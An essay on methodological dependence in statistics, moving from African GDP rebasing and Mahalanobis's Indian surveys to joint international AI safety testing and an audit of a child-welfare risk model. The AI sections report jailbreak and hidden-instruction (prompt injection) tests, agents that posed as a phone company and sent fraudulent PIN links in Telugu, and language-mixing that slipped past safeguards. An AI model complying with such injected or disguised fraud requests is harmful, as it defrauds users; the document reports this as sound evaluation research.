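A statistical office can keep its trained staff and still use them mainly to apply methods that foreigners wrote. This methodological dependence is easiest to trace in the national accounts, the tables statisticians use to calculate gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year.

Nigeria's national accounts began in 1950, when Britain's Colonial Office appointed two economists to estimate the colony's income, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Rebasing of National Accounts Statistics* (2014). A visiting World Bank mission extended their figures. Nigerian economists then took over much of the design, and a team under Professor O. Aboyade produced a fuller system in 1981 that covered oil separately for the first time. But the World Bank was involved again a few years later, when two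 of its consultants compiled accounts for Nigeria. The statistical office eventually set 1990 as its base year and was still using it more than two decades later.

### How an old base year hides new industries

Surveying every farm, shop and factory each year would cost too much, so a statistical office measures the whole economy thoroughly in one year, the base year, and then updates the result with cheaper data, such as tax receipts or the sales of large firms. An industry that did not exist in the base year, or that the office has no regular figures for, may never enter the total.

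Suppose a country's base-year survey finds farms worth 80 and registered shops worth 20. Twenty years later the office runs a new survey:

| | Base year | 20 years later, old method | 20 years later, new survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farms | 80 | 120 | 120 |
| Registered shops | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Mobile phone companies | 0 | not counted | 50 |
| Unregistered repairers and traders | 0 | not counted | 30 |
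| GDP | 100 | 160 | 240 |

Measured GDP immediately rises by 50%, although nobody is any richer. If the government owes 80, its debt-to-GDP ratio falls from 50% to 33%.

The old method can also overstate or understate growth. If farms and shops add 8 the next year, the old accounts show growth of 5% (8/160). The true rate is 3.3% (8/240) if the uncounted industries don't grow, and 10% (24/240) if they add 16.

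Statisticians remove inflation by valuing each year's output at base-year prices, which causes a further error when those prices are old. If a phone call cost 10 in the base year and costs 1 today, every extra call adds 10 to measured output. Industries whose prices have fallen therefore count for too much in the total.

### The revisions in Ghana and Nigeria

Ghana's statistical office started to replace its 1993 base year in 2002 and finished in 2010. GDP for 2006 was 60% higher in the new accounts than in the old ones, and GDP for 2010 was 75% higher. This raised estimated income per person in 2010 from $753 to $1,318. In *African growth miracle or statistical tragedy?* (2014), the economic historian Morten Jerven reports that 72% of the increase came from services, 18% from agriculture and 10% from industry. The old accounts had no data on mobile phones and had missed the growth of private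 schools. Ghana also moved to a newer edition of the international rules, but the change in definitions explains little of the increase, since the same move raised GDP in 15 European countries by an average of 2.9%.

Nigeria's revision was larger. In *Measuring Better*, the speech presenting the results, the country's chief statistician reported that the revision raised estimated GDP by 59.5% for 2010 and 89.2% for 2013 (Kale, 2014). Nigeria overtook South Africa as Africa's largest economy. Services accounted for about 95% of the net increase in 2010, and their share of GDP rose from 24% to 50%.

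Much of the difference came from a more complete list of firms. The bureau merged its own list of businesses with the tax authority's, and the list grew from 83,733 to 851,628. It also surveyed 14 sectors, raised the number of activities in the accounts from 33 to 46, and used a survey covering 69 crops, more than the old source. The contribution of oil and gas fell by 42% when the bureau began to estimate oil companies' costs from their annual reports.

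Revisions on this scale are unusual. Kale listed 24 other countries that had changed their base year. The median change was an increase of just under 10%, and GDP fell in eight countries. Guatemala had kept its old base year for 43 years, and its GDP dropped by 10.7%.

### Jerven's argument and the replies

Between the two revisions, Jerven's *Poor Numbers* (2013) argued that African GDP figures were too weak for how economists and aid agencies used them. Of the 37 sub-Saharan countries it surveyed, only ten had a base year less than ten years old, so any ranking of African countries by GDP was misleading. Jerven also thought that many economies were richer than the figures showed but had grown more slowly. An old base year understates the size of the economy, which makes a given increase look larger as a percentage, and some apparent growth comes from counting activity that already existed.

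Jerven partly blamed donors, whose preference for social surveys had drawn staff away from economic statistics, and described many offices as "a data collection agency for hire". His remedy was to invest in data that people in the country wanted and could use.

African statisticians objected strongly to Morten Jerven's *Poor Numbers*. Pali Lehohla, who headed South Africa's statistical office, threatened to withdraw the South African delegation if Jerven spoke at a meeting of the UN Economic Commission for Africa (ECA) in September 2013, and the ECA cancelled the invitation. Jerven faced the critics in Botswana the following February. ECA's *Facts and fiction of Africa's Statistics Narrative* (2014) reports that the discussion lasted more than three hours. Lehohla said the book deliberately left out a decade of rapid progress. Ben Kiregyera, a former director of the ECA's statistics centre,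 accused Jerven of sensationalism and of failing to consult senior African statisticians. Most of the critics who had read the book nevertheless accepted that statistical offices were weak and short of money. Magnus Taylor's *Have Morten Jerven and Pali Lehohla made up over 'Poor Numbers'?* reports that Lehohla even said he agreed with what Jerven had presented that day.

Seven weeks later Nigeria published its revision. The revision supported Jerven's claims about the state of the old figures. Because Nigerian statisticians had done the work, it also supported Lehohla's claims about the progress of African offices.

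International organisations disputed the numbers. The IMF and the African Development Bank each surveyed base years, and the bank concluded that the situation was "not nearly as bad as has recently been suggested". But its survey found 19 countries with base years at least ten years old, and the IMF's found 28. The surveys also disagreed about individual countries. The bank listed Ethiopia's base year as up to date, while the IMF gave it as 2000. *African Statistics Poor Numbers and Political Wrangling*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research group, says that teams at the IMF, the bank and the ECA had reached the same conclusions as Jerven. By May 2014 the bank's chief economist was saying that statisticians were failing to measure about 30% of Africa's GDP properly, according to How We Made It In Africa's *30% of GDP in Africa not being measured properly*.

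Economists disagreed most about growth. Alwyn Young used survey data on possessions such as fridges and phones, and on schooling and health, to estimate that household consumption in sub-Saharan Africa was growing by 3.4% to 3.7% a year, more than three times the rate in international databases. Jerven replied that possessions are a poor guide to income, and that the surveys covered only relatively peaceful countries. A study using satellite measurements of night-time light found that official figures tended to understate growth where they showed little, and to overstate it in some countries where they showed a lot. This fits the arithmetic above and suggests that Jerven's claim about growth holds for some countries but not as a general rule.

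Jerven's claim about levels has a similar limit. In *The Dismal State of Numbers for Economic Governance in Africa*, Jerven doubts that Ghana and Nigeria are exceptional. Kale's list suggests that their GDP revisions were exceptionally large, although most of the others also raised GDP.

Another objection is that weak methods are only part of the problem. The Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong* describes research on health and education records which found that officials had reasons to overstate progress and did so systematically, a problem that better national accounts would not fix. A review article also titled *Poor Numbers* criticizes Jerven's book for concentrating on whether the figures are accurate and leaving open whether they are the relevant ones.

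### What imported standards and surveys gave, and what they cost

The UN's System of National Accounts sets out what counts as production and how to add it up. Before such rules took hold, official statistics in newly independent African countries were piecemeal (Round, *Aid and Investment in Statistics for Africa*, 2012). By 2024, 95% of African countries had adopted the 2008 edition or were doing so, according to ECA's *Progress report on the implementation of the 2008 System of National Accounts* (2024). A shared standard lets a finance minister compare the country's tax revenue, as a share of GDP, with a neighbour's.

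Using an imported method also lends credibility. When Nigeria announced that its economy was 89% larger than previously estimated, it could answer any suspicion of manipulation by saying that it had followed the UN rules and that a joint mission from the IMF, the World Bank and the African Development Bank had certified the estimates before publication.

Ready-made surveys produced figures quickly at a time when many statistical offices were in decline. An office could adopt the questionnaire and sampling plan instead of designing its own. The World Fertility Survey reached Africa in 1977 and covered 14 countries there. The World Bank first tried its Living Standards Measurement Study, a long household questionnaire, in Côte d'Ivoire in 1985.

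In return, the offices ran surveys on subjects chosen by donors, who paid almost the whole cost of both programmes. Fertility was a major concern of American aid and of the UN's population fund. It mattered to African governments too, but few would have made it the subject of their first large survey while they had no reliable count of their own businesses.

Imported methods also depend on records that poor countries lack. In a rich country, tax data cover most trade. Ghana used value added tax receipts to update its estimates for small services after 2006, but informal traders don't pay that tax, so their growth went unmeasured. In Nigeria, the informal sector produces an estimated 42.5% of GDP.

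Farming has the same problem, especially where several crops grow on the same hillside, and some statistical offices fill the gaps in their harvest figures with rainfall data. A group of economists who distrusted African growth figures tried to correct them with rainfall data, partly repeating what the statisticians had already done.

The analysts could make that mistake because they worked far from the people who had produced the figures. Ghana did not recalculate its GDP for the years before 2006. The World Bank joined the new series to the old one in its database, and anyone who downloaded the result saw the economy appear to surge in 2006. Foreign specialists who analyzed the American-funded health surveys risked the same kind of mistake.

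### Mahalanobis and India's sample surveys

India developed its own statistical methods while it was still a colony. P. C. Mahalanobis, who taught physics in Calcutta, founded the Indian Statistical Institute there in 1931. One of its first big tasks was to measure the jute crop in Bengal. Jute was a major export, and officials were estimating the harvest from rough local reports.

The institute's staff began with small trials in 1937 and were surveying the whole province by 1941. Investigators visited small squares of land chosen at random from maps and recorded what was growing there. During the trials, Mahalanobis had them time each part of the work. Large squares gave steadier results but took longer to cover, and scattered squares meant more walking. From these timings he worked out how cost and error varied with the size and number of squares, and chose the combination that gave the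 smallest error for the money. The figures depended on Bengal's fields and roads, so a foreign manual could not have supplied them. By Mahalanobis's account, one of the jute surveys came within 1% of the crop that trade records later showed. A government count of every plot cost far more and fell about a sixth short.

Mahalanobis's best-known idea was to draw two or more overlapping samples by the same procedure and give each to a different team. The usual formula for the margin of error covers only the luck of the draw and assumes that the investigators make no mistakes. Separate teams make separate mistakes, so the gap between their results includes both. With k samples that give estimates t₁ to tₖ and an average t̄, the standard error of the average is

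√( Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² / (k(k − 1)) )

With two samples, the standard error of their average is half the gap between them. If one team estimates 520 acres and the other 500, the average is 510 and the standard error is 10. A single pair gives only a rough figure for the standard error, so survey designers use more samples or combine the gaps from many districts. If one team's estimates are higher in district after district, its supervisor should find out why. The method cannot catch a mistake that all the teams share, such as a badly worded question.

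AI testers could do the same with little extra work. Suppose two teams each write 100 questions in Kiswahili for a health chatbot, and the chatbot answers 86 of one team's questions correctly and 74 of the other's. The average is 80%, and the usual formula gives a standard error of about 2.8 points. Half the gap between the teams' scores, which is another estimate of the standard error, is 6 points. This suggests that the score depends heavily on who wrote the questions.

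After independence, the government needed figures on how people lived to plan the economy. In 1950 it launched the National Sample Survey, which the institute designed and processed while a government department ran the fieldwork. The first round covered about 1,800 villages, where investigators met more than a hundred local systems of weights and measures. In the early 1950s, the institute tested its questions by comparing what households remembered eating over a week and over a month with what they had actually eaten. It chose to ask about a month, while surveys elsewhere often used shorter periods.

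Other countries took up these methods. Mahalanobis chaired the UN's sub-commission on statistical sampling from 1947, and it drafted guidance on how to report surveys. The statistician W. Edwards Deming promoted overlapping samples in the United States, and later American health surveys used related techniques to estimate their errors. From 1950 the institute trained statisticians from Asia and Africa at an international centre in Calcutta.

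### What made India's system possible, and what became of it

The institute had customers before it had much theory, because traders and officials were willing to pay for its jute surveys. It also had a powerful protector, because Mahalanobis advised Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, and helped write the country's second five-year plan. The institute was outside the civil service and trained its own staff, and a 1959 law let it award degrees. It could therefore replace people who left, such as R. C. Bose and S. N. Roy, two of its leading theorists, who took posts in the United States around 1950. India's size helped too, since designing a survey costs about the same for five million people as for 350 million.

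India also had statisticians who could find each other's mistakes. P. V. Sukhatme, at the country's agricultural research council, tested the small plots that Mahalanobis used to measure crop yields and found that they overstated yields, because investigators tended to include plants on the edge. In a country with only one competent team, the error might have lasted for years. Sukhatme later headed the statistics division of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which spread Indian crop-survey methods to other countries.

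The system depended heavily on Mahalanobis's standing. In the early 1970s, around the time he died, the government took over the design and processing of the survey from the institute. The survey continued to produce rich data for decades, but the people who ran it were now less separate from the people who needed its results.

In 1999–2000, India's National Sample Survey asked the same households about their food over both the past week and the past month, and answers to one question seem to have influenced answers to the other. The official poverty rate fell from 36% to 26% over six years. Because economists had the household data and knew the old method, they could show that part of the fall came from the new questions.

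They had no such chance with the 2017–18 survey of household spending. A newspaper reported that it showed a fall in real spending, and the government announced in November 2019 that it would not release the results, citing problems with their quality. Earlier that year, two members of the National Statistical Commission had resigned after the government held back a report showing high unemployment. The government also postponed the 2021 census and rescheduled it for 2027. In 2025 it drafted a law to replace the institute's 1959 act, and academics protested that it would reduce the institute's autonomy.

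India avoided relying on imported statistical methods for most of its history, but this did not protect its statisticians from their own government or keep its methods up to date. In late 2025 the IMF gave India's national accounts a C, the IMF's second-lowest grade, partly because the base year was still 2011–12.

### Adopting a standard without depending on its authors

Mahalanobis relied on foreign theory, corresponded with leading British statisticians and invited them to Calcutta. An office can likewise follow the UN's accounting rules without depending on the people who wrote them, provided its staff can change how they apply the rules, repeat the work themselves and help write the next edition.

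Nigeria's bureau showed the first ability when it merged the tax authority's list of firms with its own and added entertainment to the accounts. The IMF and the World Bank provided advice and consultants, but the surveys were Nigerian. ECA's *Comparability of Africa's GDP Statistics Among National and International Outlets* (2026) explains that when offices revise only recent years, international organisations extend the series backwards by their own methods. This is one reason national and international figures for the same country and year differ by 3% or more in about a third of cases. From 2010 to 2018, the IMF's dollar figures for Nigeria's GDP averaged about 23% above those of the World Bank and the UN.

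Repeating the work is harder than doing it once. Kale expected the next base year to be 2015, with the calculations in 2016, but the bureau chose 2019 and published the results in 2025. National Bureau of Statistics' *Rebasing of Gross Domestic Product (GDP)* shows an increase of 41.7% for 2019, this time with data from the bureau's own new censuses of farms and businesses. In *Nigeria rebases its economy again, here's what sets it apart* (2025), a bureau official told Africa Check that the rebasing should have happened sooner. The delay also made the revision easier to attack. A Nigerian economist called the new figures an abuse of statistics, and a revision that comes every five years is much harder to present as a political trick.

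Liberia tried and failed to produce an authoritative new GDP estimate, according to Jerven, Kale and colleagues in *GDP Revisions and Updating Statistical Systems in Sub-Saharan Africa*. In 2024 Sudan was still valuing its output at 1981/82 prices. A statistical standard does little for an office that cannot afford the surveys needed to apply it. Borrowed tools also do little for an office if their supplier leaves. In October 2025 Statistics Denmark (2025) announced a new version of ERETES, a program that African offices use to compile their national accounts, and the end of the project in the same newsletter. Those offices will need someone in their own country who can repair the program.

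Developing countries have some say in the rules for national accounts. Five international organisations and the UN's regional commissions oversaw the 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, according to ECOSOC (2025), the UN's economic and social council. The UN Statistics Division's *Members of the Advisory Expert Group on National Accounts* (2025) lists officials from Morocco, the Bahamas, Georgia and Argentina. But a seat gives a country more influence if it brings its own results. Ten African countries joined online seminars about testing the new edition, and several wanted better treatment of informal work, yet none gave details of any test it had run. Mahalanobis could cite years of Indian surveys when he argued about sampling at the UN. A country that wants to change an AI benchmark written abroad will need similar evidence, such as its own test results showing that the benchmark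 misjudges answers in its languages.

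## Studies of who designs and who runs joint AI tests

In July 2025, Kenya's AI safety institute wrote ten tasks about fraud for an international AI test that nine public institutes carried out together. Singapore's institute ran the tasks on its own software, wrote the marking guides and led the analysis.

Adan and colleagues studied how common this division of work is. They examined twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, and the part each institute played in the three joint testing exercises published so far. In these exercises, several countries' AI safety institutes test AI models together. Three researchers independently coded every African project from public documents, then settled disagreements by discussion.

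### Design authority and infrastructure authority

Design authority is control over what an evaluation tests, which tasks it uses and how it is scored. It has two levels. A team with framework authority sets the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to mark an answer. A team with content authority supplies tasks, data or languages under someone else's rules. Kenya had content authority in July 2025.

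Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, model access, data and money that a test runs on. Adan and colleagues credit a team with it if the team controls these resources for the funded period and no provider can withdraw them at will. Combining the two kinds of authority gives four configurations:

| Configuration | Who designs the test | Who controls the infrastructure | Example |
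|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly or entirely outsiders | Outsiders | A Spanish-led study of ultrasound scans |
| Dependent innovation | The local team | Outsiders, or nobody | AfroBench |
| Constrained independence | The local team | The local team, at least in part | InkubaLM |
| Execution without design | Outsiders | The team that runs the test | The EU's AI Office in July 2025 |

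Hospitals in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda collected scans from 120 pregnant patients for the ultrasound study. Researchers in Spain trained the model, designed the tests and did the analysis. Ten co-authors from African institutions received credit for collecting images. The model ran on one standard graphics card, so a shortage of hardware cannot explain why the work happened in Spain.

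AfroBench, a benchmark from the African research community Masakhane, combines 22 datasets covering 64 African languages, but its designers ran the tests on free credits from Google and OpenAI. Lelapa AI, a South African company, built and tested InkubaLM, a small language model for five languages. It used eight high-end chips through free Microsoft credits. Microsoft could have withdrawn the credits, but Lelapa owned the model and had investors' money to fall back on. Unlike any of the African projects, the EU's AI Office ran hacking tests that others had designed.

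Of the twelve projects, four were extractive collaborations, five were dependent innovation and three had constrained independence. Two of the five dependent projects ran no models. In one, Kenyan researchers criticised HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, for neglecting tropical diseases and relying on expert opinion. They proposed an alternative based on clinical guidelines but did not test it.

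### The pilot exercise of 2024

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) still lists all ten.

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a joint test that the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran just before the network's first meeting. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on three public benchmarks and got different results. On school maths problems, the model first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, against 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the American one. The teams compared their code and found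 that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answer in different ways. After they aligned these settings, the score in Singapore's test rose to 96.2%.

American, Singaporean and British teams agreed to run the same model on the same reading test. The model scored 82.7 in the American run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. The American team had spent more time on the wording of its instructions. Since the model and the benchmark were the same, the gaps came from choices made by the people running the test. An institute that only supplies questions has no say in those choices.

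The American team also ran the benchmark that covered fourteen languages. The model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba, but the team had given it worked examples only in English. Network members discussed the results and concluded that native speakers could help make the testing more balanced. Adan and colleagues found no record of an African role in the analysis.

### The multilingual exercise of February 2025

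Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The multilingual part covered English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes this part in detail.

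The institutes translated about 700 English prompts, though not all of them into every language. The prompts dealt with privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. Singapore ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model graded the answers, and then people who knew each language graded them too. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own set-ups to see whether the results changed.

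The human markers judged 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English. They did worst against jailbreaking, where at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

Speakers of the languages noticed problems that a score would not show. One Kiswahili answer began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the marking model recorded it as not refusing. Canada's team, which marked the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, noted that a question about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested respect for copyright, because the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016.

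### The agent exercise of July 2025

Agents are models that can use tools, such as email or a payment service, to complete a task. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how two agents handled 156 tasks in English and eight other languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful. In others the request was harmless, but the agent came across a file with hidden malicious instructions or had to notice that it was about to leak a password. The tools were simulated.

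An agent passed if it refused the harmful request or finished the harmless one safely. The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. In Kiswahili, the larger passed 51% and the smaller 20%. With 156 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points, and Singapore ran each test only once, so small differences between languages mean little.

Some passing results were also misleading. Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. Canada's team attributed this to the models' poor Farsi, which made them worse at following the attacker's instructions, and expected the models to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

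Britain led a separate set of hacking tests. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran them on two open-weight models, and Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. On one benchmark, 40% of one model's failed attempts showed signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files.

### Automated judges in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili

Two more models judged the agents' work on fraud and leaks. Depending on the judge and the language, they disagreed with human judges on 15% to 41% of tasks, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili, the two models' disagreement rates averaged about 40%.

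Errors on that scale can hide the difference between a fairly safe agent and a dangerous one. Suppose a judge gives the wrong mark on 40% of tasks at random. An agent that really passes 51% of its tasks will appear to pass 0.51 × 0.6 + 0.49 × 0.4, or 50%. One that really passes 20% will appear to pass 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.80 × 0.4, or 44%, so a gap of 31 points shrinks to 6. The real judges were usually too lenient rather than wrong at random, which makes an unsafe agent look safer.

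In one of Kenya's tasks, the agent had to pose as a salesperson and talk a customer through a payment by phone code. Both agents did so in English and in Telugu. One judge marked this a failure in English and a pass in Telugu.

An institute can correct for a poor judge only if it has people to mark a sample by hand. The network had Kenyan staff for Kiswahili, but it has no Indian member, so Canada's institute handled Telugu and Singapore's handled Hindi.

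### Kenya's part, and Canada's

In February 2025 Kenya's institute marked Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. Five months later it also wrote its ten fraud tasks, built the simulated tools they needed, translated the tests into Kiswahili and helped study the records of the hacking tests. Four Kenyan staff co-authored each report.

Kenya's tasks proved useful elsewhere. In one, the agent had to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and send a customer a link to "update" the PIN for M-Pesa, its mobile money service. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu. For the Hindi version, Singapore's team replaced Safaricom and M-Pesa with Airtel and Airtel Money. The other tasks came from public benchmarks, mostly first written in English, and none seems likely to have covered this kind of fraud as closely.

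Even so, the public record does not show Kenya running a model in any exercise. Adan and colleagues recorded each institute's part in all three. The institutes that led an exercise always ran models too. "Contributed" means that the records show other work, such as translating or marking, but no model runs:

| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and Britain | Led | Led | Led |
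| United States | Led | Contributed | Did not take part |
| Japan | No record | Led | Contributed |
| Australia | No record | Ran models | Ran models |
| France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office | No record | Contributed | Ran models |
| Canada and Kenya | No record | Contributed | Contributed |

The table draws on 29 records, one for each institute in each exercise it could have joined. Most members had no documented role in the pilot, because the published account names only the three leaders.

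National income does not fully explain which countries run the models. Canada, much like Kenya, translated and marked answers in several languages and wrote up the results, and neither country has any recorded model runs. But this role may matter less to Canada, which has universities and companies that can test models outside the network. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years but no documented computing power of its own.

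Australia ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises without leading either. For the agent exercise, it drew on researchers from five outside organisations, including a unit of the national science agency and a university institute, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*. A country with few government testers but a good computer science department could also try drawing on outside researchers.

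### African-led benchmarks and free credits

Masakhane's benchmarks show that African researchers can design large evaluations without outsiders in charge. For IrokoBench, translators put three English tests into 17 African languages by hand. The Uhura team translated two tests into six languages the same way.

Translation alone does not make a test fit local conditions, though. A model may do badly on a translated question because it is weak in the language or because the question makes little sense locally. People also mix languages in ways that a translated test leaves out. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) describes an experiment in which harmful requests got past a model's safeguards about 9% of the time in English and 69% of the time when the wording mixed languages.

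All these teams ran their tests on short-term resources. IrokoBench used five sources of money or computing, each with its own application. AfroBench has a smaller version, meant to be affordable for others to run. None of the access programmes that the twelve projects used renews automatically, so a team with credits to test this year's models may have none to test next year's. The commercial providers also do not disclose their rules on what researchers may publish.

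Credits from an AI company also create a potential conflict of interest. OpenAI gave the Uhura team free credits to test its models, and several team members worked for OpenAI. The AI Evaluator Forum, the organisation behind the AEF-1 standard, asks in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) that evaluators who work inside AI companies accept no payment that depends on their findings. A company that decides each renewal could turn free credits into such a payment by basing its decision on the results. Adan and colleagues report no case of a provider refusing a team because of its results, but a team might become cautious anyway, and public documents would not show it.

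Two of the cheaper projects avoided this problem. Sunbird AI's speech-recognition study used 270 hours of training audio in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu and 6,910 test samples. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for its 20 or so GPU-hours, which would cost about $100 at an illustrative price of $5 an hour. Collecting and checking the audio must have cost far more.

The SAfriSenti project, run by South African universities, had no funding of its own. The researchers collected more than 115,000 tweets in five southern African languages and built a partly automated system for labelling the mood of each one with the help of volunteer native speakers. They used the universities' computers and paid for some cloud services. The number of volunteers limited the project more than the hardware did.

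Adan and colleagues rate both projects highly for independence, and both deserve that rating within their field. But each team worked with models it could run itself, so no company could cut off its access. Neither project shows that a team could test a company's closed chatbot as cheaply or as freely.

### How strong the argument is

The main conclusion, that independence follows infrastructure authority, is partly true by definition. Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, and they acknowledge the overlap. They also report that design authority alone never raised independence above "partial" in their cases. But they define "partial" as control over design and publication by a team that depends on infrastructure someone else can withdraw, so a team with only design authority could not have scored higher.

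The definitions did not determine how often African teams would control their own infrastructure, and only Sunbird and SAfriSenti fully did. The definitions also did not determine who would run the models in the joint exercises, so the findings on both points are still useful.

The results also depend on how the researchers classify funding. They count a foundation's grant as the evaluator's own, because the funder cannot take it back at will, but they count a company's credits as only partly the evaluator's or not at all. This is reasonable for a single study. Over ten years the difference shrinks, because grants end too, and the history of statistical offices suggests that a funder can shape an office's work without withdrawing money. If grants also counted as only partly the evaluator's, only SAfriSenti would keep its top rating for infrastructure.

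The sample has only twelve projects, all found through public documents, so it would miss unpublished tests by a ministry or central bank. Two of the twelve are Kenya's roles in the joint exercises, so comparing the African projects with the network counts some evidence twice.

Documents also cannot show why an institute took a particular role. Canada may have preferred to contribute languages, and Kenya may have agreed to write tasks because that was the best use of a small team. There was also a good technical reason for one institute to run everything, because the pilot had shown that small differences in settings could change a score by several points, and a single operator avoids those differences. But an error by that operator affects every language, so Japan's and Australia's separate runs were valuable.

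The evidence on automated judges also does not fit neatly with an explanation based on power. In the agent exercise, the judges, over which Kenya had little control, did badly in Kiswahili. But in the multilingual exercise, the judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese, on 18.9% of answers, although Japan helped to lead the exercise and ran its own tests. Kiswahili was not among the six languages with more than 5% disagreement. The agent exercise, which came later, used different judges, one of which officially supported only English, and its tasks were harder to mark. Those differences probably matter more than who was in charge.

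Adan and colleagues propose that each institute in a joint exercise should lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring, and should have direct access to the models. They also want written terms that last several years and a right for participants to keep using the datasets and tools they helped build. These conditions would help Kenya even if it chose its present role, because it could change its mind later.

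Part of this is already possible, because Singapore put the datasets from the multilingual exercise online, along with its own testing software, and anyone can download the two models. Kenya's institute could rerun the Kiswahili part, which comes to at most about 1,400 answers from the two models. It would have to choose its own judge, since the published report does not name the one Singapore used, but it already has people who can mark the answers. Kenya is limited here more by a lack of computing power and staff time than by a lack of permission. The agent exercise would be harder to repeat, because the published report identifies its models only by letters and the larger agent is not open-weight.

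## Audits of AI systems already in use in developing countries

The joint exercises tested models on simulated tasks. Auditors examine systems that ministries and hospitals already use, so they can compare a system's output with what later happened to real people. *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, by Galdon Clavell and Magaard, draws on ten years of this work. It was published in July 2026 by the Eticas Foundation, the non-profit arm of an auditing company.

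### What the count covers

The paper's total of fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in ten years includes second-party audits, in which the auditors work for a client, and third-party audits, in which they are independent of everyone involved. The distinction is loose, since the paper describes its authors' own audit of a Brazilian hospital system as both.

The 234 Latin American algorithms that they compare with this total come from Galdon Clavell's 2025 study for the UN Development Programme. The two numbers cannot be combined into an audit rate, because the audits come from several regions and include private products, while the 234 algorithms belong to one region's public sector. For most of the 234, the researchers who compiled the lists could not find out who operates the system or whether it still runs.

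The count also seems to leave out some testing, such as *Beyond technology*, a hospital study of 122,703 alarms from the same Brazilian system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audit in Southeast Asia, but AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot there that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. One firm ran simulated conversations with the virtual assistant at Singapore's Changi Airport. These were voluntary tests in a rich country, so the gap in poorer countries is still very large.

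### The unreleased audit of a child-welfare model

Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a national system in a Latin American country that it has agreed not to name. The international institution that funded the system prompted the audit. Every month, the model scores children using 280 variables from seven sources, such as school and criminal records. Local childhood offices in pilot areas then receive alerts about the children in the top 5%.

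The model predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that separates children from their families, although officials describe the score as the child's risk of harm. The auditors looked at five possible targets and concluded that this one was chosen because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer serious harm without entering the programme, because it is full, a judge decides otherwise or nobody reports the case. The model therefore gives higher scores to children who resemble the agency's past cases.

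The model's headline result was an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, meaning that it had a 94% chance of scoring a randomly chosen child who entered the programme higher than a randomly chosen child who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5. At the alert level in use, however, the model flagged only 73% of the children who entered the programme.

About 3 children in 1,000 enter the programme. The table shows what this means for 100,000 children if the offices flag 5,000 of them. The last column is for a hypothetical event that affects 300 children in 1,000, assuming the model is equally good at telling affected children from unaffected ones.

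| Per 100,000 children | Event affects 3 in 1,000 | Event affects 300 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Children who enter the programme | 300 | 30,000 |
| Of these, flagged (73%) | 219 | 21,900 |
| Of these, missed | 81 | 8,100 |
| Other children flagged (4.8%) | 4,781 | about 3,360 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 4.4% | about 87% |

The score would be 0.94 in both columns, because the calculation compares one child from each group and ignores the size of the groups. It does not show that only one alert in 23 is right in the first case. The rarity of the event leaves the score unchanged but makes it a worse guide to how many alerts are right, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard are not quite correct to say that rarity inflates the score.

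The score also averages over every possible alert level, including ones that no office could use. An office with enough staff to visit half of all children would miss very few cases, which raises the model's score, but the offices look only at the top 5%.

Catching 73% of cases with such a short list is still useful, since a random list of the same length would catch 5%. But a caseworker may read 0.94 as "94% accurate" and dismiss a worrying case because the model did not flag it. Accuracy would be a poor guide anyway, because a model that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99.7% of children. The auditors recommended giving caseworkers the detection rate.

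They also found that the model treated groups of children differently:

- It rated children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Many migrant children lack a national identity number, so the records probably miss some of those in most danger.
- Indigenous children received higher scores than others, although the developers had left indigenous status out of the model. Leaving it out did not remove the difference and made it harder to monitor.
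- The model used 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers.
- A child with a relative who had passed through the protection agency was almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk score. This may reflect real danger, but it also means that one contact with the agency marks the whole family.
- The developers left out 16- and 17-year-olds and children without information on their parents when they trained and tested the model. The system scores these children anyway.

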